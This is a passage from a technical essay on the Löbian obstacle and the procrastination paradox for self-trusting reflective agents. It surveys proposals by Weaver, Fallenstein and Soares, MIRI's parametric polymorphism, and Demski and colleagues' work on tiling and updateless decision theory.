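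The inductor's calibration theorems don't correct this error, because they cover only sentences that PA proves or refutes. PA can't refute Later(n) here. If it could, the probability the inductor assigns to it would approach zero and the agents would start pressing again.

A stricter rule changes the outcome. Suppose agent n waits only if Pₙ(Later(n)) is at least 1 − 1/n.

1. Suppose nobody presses after some day m. Then Pₙ(Later(n)) is at least 1 − 1/n for every n greater than m.
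2. For each such n, PA can check that nobody presses between days m and n, so it proves that Later(n) and Later(m) are equivalent. The inductor learns to price such pairs almost equally, so Pₙ(Later(m)) approaches 1.
3. By non-dogmatism, PA proves Later(m).
4. PA is sound, so somebody does press after day m. This contradicts the assumption.

Infinitely many agents therefore press. The argument works for any computable threshold that approaches 1 or is fixed at 1. Agents that share a reflective assignment and use a threshold of 1 never press, because their assignment can give probability 1 to a press that never happens, whereas P∞ can't give probability 1 to anything false.

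However, an agent that maximizes expected utility can't simply adopt the stricter rule. If pressing always reduces utility by 0.01, the agent's threshold is 0.99. A threshold of 1 − 1/n is right only if pressing on day n reduces utility by 1/n. If the reduction is constant, the stricter rule would make the agent press on days when it expected waiting to be better.

The agents could keep the 0.99 threshold if each counted only presses in the near future. Suppose agent n waits only if it is at least 99% confident that somebody will press within the next 2ⁿ days. If nobody pressed after day m, PA could refute this claim for every n from m on by simulating the agents for the whole period. The inductor's probability for the claim would then approach zero, so a later agent would press, which contradicts the assumption. Infinitely many agents therefore press under this rule also. The length of the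 period can be any computable function of n, but the period must have an end that PA can check.

None of these arguments establishes when the first press happens. A logical inductor can price every sentence at $1 for its first million days, and the first million agents would then wait under any of these rules.

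## Can a reflective agent be designed without the defect?

An agent whose beliefs a computer can work out, even if only in the limit, has to give some weight to nonstandard numbers, but it need not be certain of an ω-inconsistent set of sentences. Several designs avoid that certainty, the Löbian obstacle, or both, but each gives up something an agent might want: knowledge of its own beliefs, the inference from "I can justify this" to "this is true", goals without a time limit, or proof.

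### A limit on every design

The limit comes from the Gaifman condition, which forces a coherent assignment P to agree with arithmetical truth. Mercier and colleagues prove this step by step:

1. Start with sentences that a finite calculation settles, such as "every number below 100 has F" for a property F that a computer can check. PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so P correctly gives them probability 1 or 0.
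2. Suppose P is right about A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, and consider "some n has A". If this is true, some A(k) is true and has probability 1. Since A(k) implies "some n has A", that sentence has probability 1 too.
3. If "some n has A" is false, every A(k) has probability 0. So "one of 0 to n has A" has probability 0 for every n, and by the Gaifman condition "some n has A" also has probability 0.
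4. "All n have A" is the denial of "some n lacks A", so P is right about it as well.
5. We can build every sentence of arithmetic, up to provable equivalence, by repeating these steps finitely many times. So P gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

If a formula of arithmetic defined P, then "P gives x probability 1" would be a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The proof uses only sentences of pure arithmetic, so it still applies if we add a symbol for the agent's own probabilities.

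Requiring every possible world to contain only the ordinary numbers doesn't help either, because it implies the Gaifman condition. Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem and proposed a looser sense of "definable", in which an assignment counts as definable if a formula defines its values for simple observation sentences, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 5 lands tails". They chose these sentences because, in their framework, the probabilities of these sentences determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves the agent without definable probabilities for the sentences that made arithmetic worth including.

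The theorem applies to AI because a program's beliefs are computable at each moment, so if they converge, a formula of arithmetic defines their limit. If that limit is coherent, it must violate the Gaifman condition and give some probability to worlds with nonstandard numbers. In fact, it must give probability zero to the complete list of arithmetical truths, by the same argument as for the limit of a logical inductor.

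But that limit also shows that such an agent need not be certain of an ω-inconsistent set, since an inductor over PA becomes certain only of PA's theorems. So designers can hope to remove the false certainty, though not the weight on nonstandard models. To do this, they will have to give up the outer reflection principle, because any coherent agent that satisfies it is wrongly certain of the sentence G.

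### Giving up knowledge of one's own beliefs

Löb's theorem depends on three derivability conditions and a self-referential sentence. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* keeps the self-referential sentence, on the grounds that people can reason about such sentences and advanced AI will too. The paper drops the third condition, positive introspection, under which an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A.

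The paper proposes two logics of knowledge and belief. In both, the agent never believes a contradiction, whatever it knows is true, and it believes whatever it knows. The stronger logic adds that if the agent believes A, it doesn't believe that it fails to know A. The paper rejects the more demanding rule that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes. Since knowing A implies believing A, that rule would restore positive introspection. Negative introspection, under which an agent that doesn't believe A believes that it doesn't, must be dropped for the same reason.

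To show that Löb's theorem fails, the paper describes an agent who considers only one world possible, in which p is false and she doesn't believe p. She believes "if I believe p, then p" because she thinks the first half is false. Löb's theorem would require her to believe p, but she doesn't.

I don't think this example supports the design. It also satisfies positive introspection, so it would support the standard logics that the paper rejects just as well. Those logics have problems only when they contain a self-referential sentence, and the example has none.

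The evidence is better for the part of the logic that concerns belief. If we read "believes" as "gives probability 1", the theory RKf satisfies that part's requirements, contains self-referential sentences and is consistent.

The part that concerns knowledge fails. Let L be equivalent to "the agent doesn't know L".

1. If the agent knew L, L would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent doesn't know L.
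2. This is equivalent to L, so the logic proves L.
3. By necessitation, the agent knows L, which contradicts line 1.

This argument doesn't use positive introspection, so giving up that principle alone wouldn't avoid the contradiction. The designer would also have to give up either necessitation or the principle that knowledge is true.

The logic has no numbers, so we must add arithmetic before we can ask whether an agent that uses only the belief part is ω-inconsistent. RKf shows that the resulting theory can be ω-consistent. But if we also add the rule that an agent who believes every instance of a generalization believes the generalization, McGee's theorem applies and the theory becomes ω-inconsistent.

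The Löbian obstacle remains in either case. An agent that believed "if I believe A, then A" for every sentence A would still contradict itself over a sentence equivalent to "I don't believe this sentence". A probabilistic agent that trusts everything it is 99% sure of contradicts itself in the same way. Neither contradiction depends on positive introspection, so giving up positive introspection blocks Löb's theorem but doesn't let the agent trust its beliefs in general.

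The reactor controller couldn't adopt this design anyway, because it believes what its theory T proves, and if T proves A, then T also proves that T proves A. Only an agent whose beliefs don't come from formal proof can lack positive introspection.

### Giving up the step from "justified" to "true"

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a certain sentence A. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same system, S. The assistant reports that it has proved A. By Löb's theorem, the machine generally can't infer A from this report. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the proof will pass.

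The designers could simply let the machine act when it learns that S proves A. Weaver gives two cases that this doesn't cover:

- The machine may prove "A, or S proves A" without proving either half. Both halves seem to justify the action, but the machine has no permission to act on the whole sentence.
- The machine may prove "for every n, S proves A(n)" when it needs "for every n, A(n)". For example, let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that it proves every A(n): either n doesn't code such a proof, which S can check, or it does, and then S is inconsistent and proves everything. But "for every n, A(n)" says that S is consistent, which S can't prove.

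Weaver solves this by adding a predicate, "is assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. If A holds, A is assertible. If an implication and its premise are assertible, so is its conclusion. A generalization is assertible exactly when all its instances are.

The system leaves out two familiar principles. One is "if A is assertible, then A". Weaver considers this circular, because accepting it means trusting every justification, including those that use the principle itself. The other is the law of excluded middle for claims about assertibility, which states that each sentence either is or isn't assertible.

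These omissions keep the liar sentence from causing a contradiction. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible, because everything that holds is. But L also implies that it isn't, so L is false. In ordinary logic, we could then conclude that L is assertible, but here we can conclude only that it would be contradictory for L to be unassertible.

The system can also prove, by induction on the length of the proof, that everything it proves is assertible. An extra axiom states that all the basic axioms are assertible, and the extra axiom is itself assertible because it holds. Each step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to an assertible sentence. The system can then combine the assertible instances "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" into the statement that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Gödel's second theorem, because the system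 can't go on to infer that it is consistent.

Weaver then lets the machine perform an action if it proves that the required sentence is *assertible*. This rule covers the assistant's report and both of the harder cases. It is also safe for arithmetic if the axioms of S are true, because the system then never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible.

The system is also ω-consistent, because all its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers if we count every sentence as assertible. McGee's theorem doesn't apply, because the system has no rule that a sentence and its negation are never both assertible. But the system's self-trust is weak. It proves that its conclusions are justified, but since its axioms allow every sentence to be assertible, it can't prove that any sentence is not assertible, not even 0 = 1.

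### Successors that act

A successor that acts for itself is harder to trust than an assistant that only reports theorems, because the machine has to approve all the successor's decisions in advance. Weaver considers agents that each require a proof that their action makes the goal assertible a certain number of times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the reactor is safe".

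1. The first agent knows that its successor will act, and that it will act only on a proof that its action makes the goal assertible k times over.
2. Whatever the system proves is assertible. So it is assertible that the successor's action has this effect.
3. The handover therefore makes the goal assertible k + 1 times over.

The first agent can approve the successor if its own required number is k + 1. With ordinary numbers, trust would run out after finitely many handovers, as it does in the hierarchy T₀, T₁, T₂. To avoid this, Weaver adds infinitely many names κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … for the required numbers, with axioms stating that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on.

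Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite number of these axioms, so the system is still consistent if its base theory is. But together the axioms place κ₁ above every ordinary number. The system proves that some number equals κ₁, and it also proves, for each particular n, that κ₁ is not n. It avoids the Löbian obstacle only by becoming ω-inconsistent. Weaver acknowledges that the solution is nonstandard and suspects that nothing else would work unless the problem changed.

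The design doesn't seem to prevent procrastination either. Suppose each agent in the endless line can press the button itself if it finds nothing better to do. Each then knows that its successor will act somehow, and the argument above allows it to hand over without pressing. Since handing over counts as acting, every agent may hand over, and the button is never pressed.

### Giving up goals without a time limit

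*A simple model of the Löbstacle* points out that trust that is too strong leads to contradiction, and somewhat weaker trust can lead to endless delay. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how closely the two failures are connected. It describes an agent with a default plan and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the default is to press the button, an agent that reasons in ZFC presses it, because it can't prove that leaving the job to its successor is safe. The Löbian obstacle therefore protects this agent from procrastination.

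MIRI researchers developed a design called parametric polymorphism to escape both problems. In a simple version, every agent uses the same theory T, which is PA plus a name κ for an unspecified natural number and a limited form of trust:

if κ is above 0 and T proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

T refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. Its theorems are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the trust axioms require nothing, so they are true, and everything T proves about κ is true of 0. If κ is 1, the axioms require only that what T proves about κ be true of 0, which we have just shown. The same reasoning applies to every later number. T is therefore ω-consistent, unlike Weaver's system, which has an endless series of names.

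The reactor controller can use T if we give its goal a time limit. Each day, it acts only if T proves that the action prevents a meltdown that day and for the next κ days. The same rule applies if it considers handing over to a successor the next day.

1. The successor will act only if T proves that its action prevents a meltdown tomorrow and for κ days after that.
2. If κ is above 0, T's trust in itself implies that there will be no meltdown tomorrow or for κ − 1 days after that.
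3. If today is safe too, there will be no meltdown today or for the next κ days.
4. If κ is 0, only today matters, and today is safe.

The handover passes the test. The successor can use the same argument, and so can its own successor, with no loss of strength. Reasoning outside T, we can also conclude that the reactor will never melt down, because T's theorems are true for every ordinary value of κ. The agents can't draw this conclusion in T, which proves safety only for the unspecified κ.

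The design also prevents procrastination. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses the button today or within the next κ days. If an agent waited because of a proof in T that waiting would meet the goal, the proof's conclusion would have to hold even when κ is 0, so somebody would have to press the button today. But nobody presses it today if the agent waits, so there can be no such proof, and the agent presses the button.

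The drawback appears with goals like "this rocket will reach another star someday". If T proves that the successor's plan achieves this, an agent can conclude only that the plan works *if κ is above 0*. T can't prove that κ is above 0, because its theorems also hold when κ is 0. So no agent can leave the rest of the mission to its successor on the basis of such a proof.

### What discounting adds

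Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting can give open-ended goals a more suitable form. Suppose each day brings a reward between 0 and 1, which loses 10% of its remaining value with each day of delay. All the rewards after the first 50 days are then worth at most about 0.05 in total. We can express the claim that plan A is at least as good as plan B as a condition on every pair of time limits: A's rewards up to its limit, plus the highest possible rewards afterwards, are worth at least as much as B's rewards up to its own limit.

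If A is actually worse, a finite calculation shows that this claim fails for some pair of limits. The claim therefore has the same form as "the world is never destroyed", and agents that use Fallenstein's chain of consistency proofs can trust one another about it. For such goals, an endless series of sound theories avoids the Löbian obstacle without ω-inconsistency.

The method has trouble with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that rewriting is better than carrying on as it is. The program must therefore prove something about how well it would do if it carried on. Because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent, it can't rule out that its future self will derive a contradiction, accept any suggestion as a result, and happen to accept the best one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove that any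 rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin takes a similar approach to programs that can inspect and change themselves while running, arguing that each change should carry a proof. This can work for a property that has to hold only until the next change. But a proof that the property will survive all later changes would rely on the proof checker never approving a false claim, and Löb's theorem limits what the program can prove about the checker's reliability.

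Part of the MIRI approach exists as software. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a principle of the form "if A is provable, then A" in HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. They had to assume that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite number so large that standard set theory can't prove it exists. Their extension to model polymorphism, a related technique, assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

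*Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on the open problems in this area, says that parametric polymorphism and a design called the consistency waterfall each solve both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The post adds that researchers are still dissatisfied with these designs but haven't explained clearly why. One concern it raises is trust in reasoning that an agent finds in its environment. In Weaver's example of this difficulty, an assistant reports that some theorem of ordinary mathematics has been proved in T. An agent using T can infer only that if κ is above 0, the theorem is true, so it still has to check the proof.

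### Giving up proof

An agent that maximizes expected utility may only need to expect that replacing or changing its successor would do no good, rather than prove that the successor's beliefs are true. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times. An agent's design tiles if its earlier selves trust its later ones.

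Many agents fail this test even if their reasoning is flawless. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that thinks only about its present situation will refuse. Before the toss, the same agent would want to modify itself into one that pays.

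Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, a proposal by Wei Dai in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. One version chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. The short proof that this version tiles assumes that rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. For any plan that includes self-modification, some plan without it leads to the same behavior, so it is just as good. But such an agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. This breaks the Vingean principle, because no later decision is left unknown.

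Another version of the agent chooses its response to each situation separately, so an earlier decision depends on an unknown later one. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

1. A modification that forces a particular response tomorrow is worth the same as leaving tomorrow's self alone and having it give that response anyway.
2. So the modification is worth no more than the best combination of responses today and tomorrow.
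3. The agent expects tomorrow's self to choose the response that belongs to the best combination, even though it doesn't know which response that is.
4. Leaving tomorrow's self alone is therefore at least as good as modifying it.

Line 3 requires strong assumptions. The agent must be certain which rule it will use to choose, and certain that choosing separately won't cause its selves to miscoordinate. They could miscoordinate if, for example, both had to press a green button to get $10 but each expected the other to press a red one for $5. The agent must also value "whatever I choose tomorrow" at least as highly as if it already knew the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that the assumption almost breaks the Vingean principle. The theorem also covers only modifications that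 change a single response and don't trigger further modifications.

These results are presented as mathematical sketches. They avoid the Löbian obstacle because no step requires the agent to prove that its later beliefs are true. But they don't settle whether the agent's self-model is ω-inconsistent, since they don't specify how the agent assigns probabilities to statements about its own expectations.

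Demski and colleagues suggest that working in Christiano's framework would improve the theorem. I doubt this would be enough to remove the defect. An agent in that framework satisfies the outer reflection principle, so it would be certain of an ω-inconsistent set of sentences about itself. It would also be least reliable when two quantities are exactly equal, and it has to compare expected utilities to find the best action. If two actions tied, the agent might be certain that one was better by an amount smaller than any ordinary fraction.

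Demski and colleagues prefer to start from logical induction, which doesn't force this false certainty on the agent. But updateless agents rely on their earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so an agent that acts on them could commit itself to nearly anything. They want the agent to act as though it had learned from later reasoning whenever that would help, but they don't yet have a condition that guarantees this.

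To plan for every state of mind it might reach, the agent also needs probabilities for sentences that list all its future prices, but on any given day these sentences are far longer than those the inductor has considered. Sam Eisenstat's proposed modification, Bayesian logical induction, assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change in prices amounts to conditioning on the sentence that lists the new prices. According to Demski and colleagues, the result is still a logical inductor. If so, and if its base theory is sound, then in the limit it won't be certain of an ω-inconsistent set of sentences.

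However, Eisenstat's requirements are too weak, because an agent can meet them by being certain, in its probabilities for the long sentences, that its prices will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a few more requirements would be enough for a tiling theorem. For example, the agent's expected value for a sum should equal the sum of its expected values, and its confidence in a generalization should carry over to each instance, however long the sentence.
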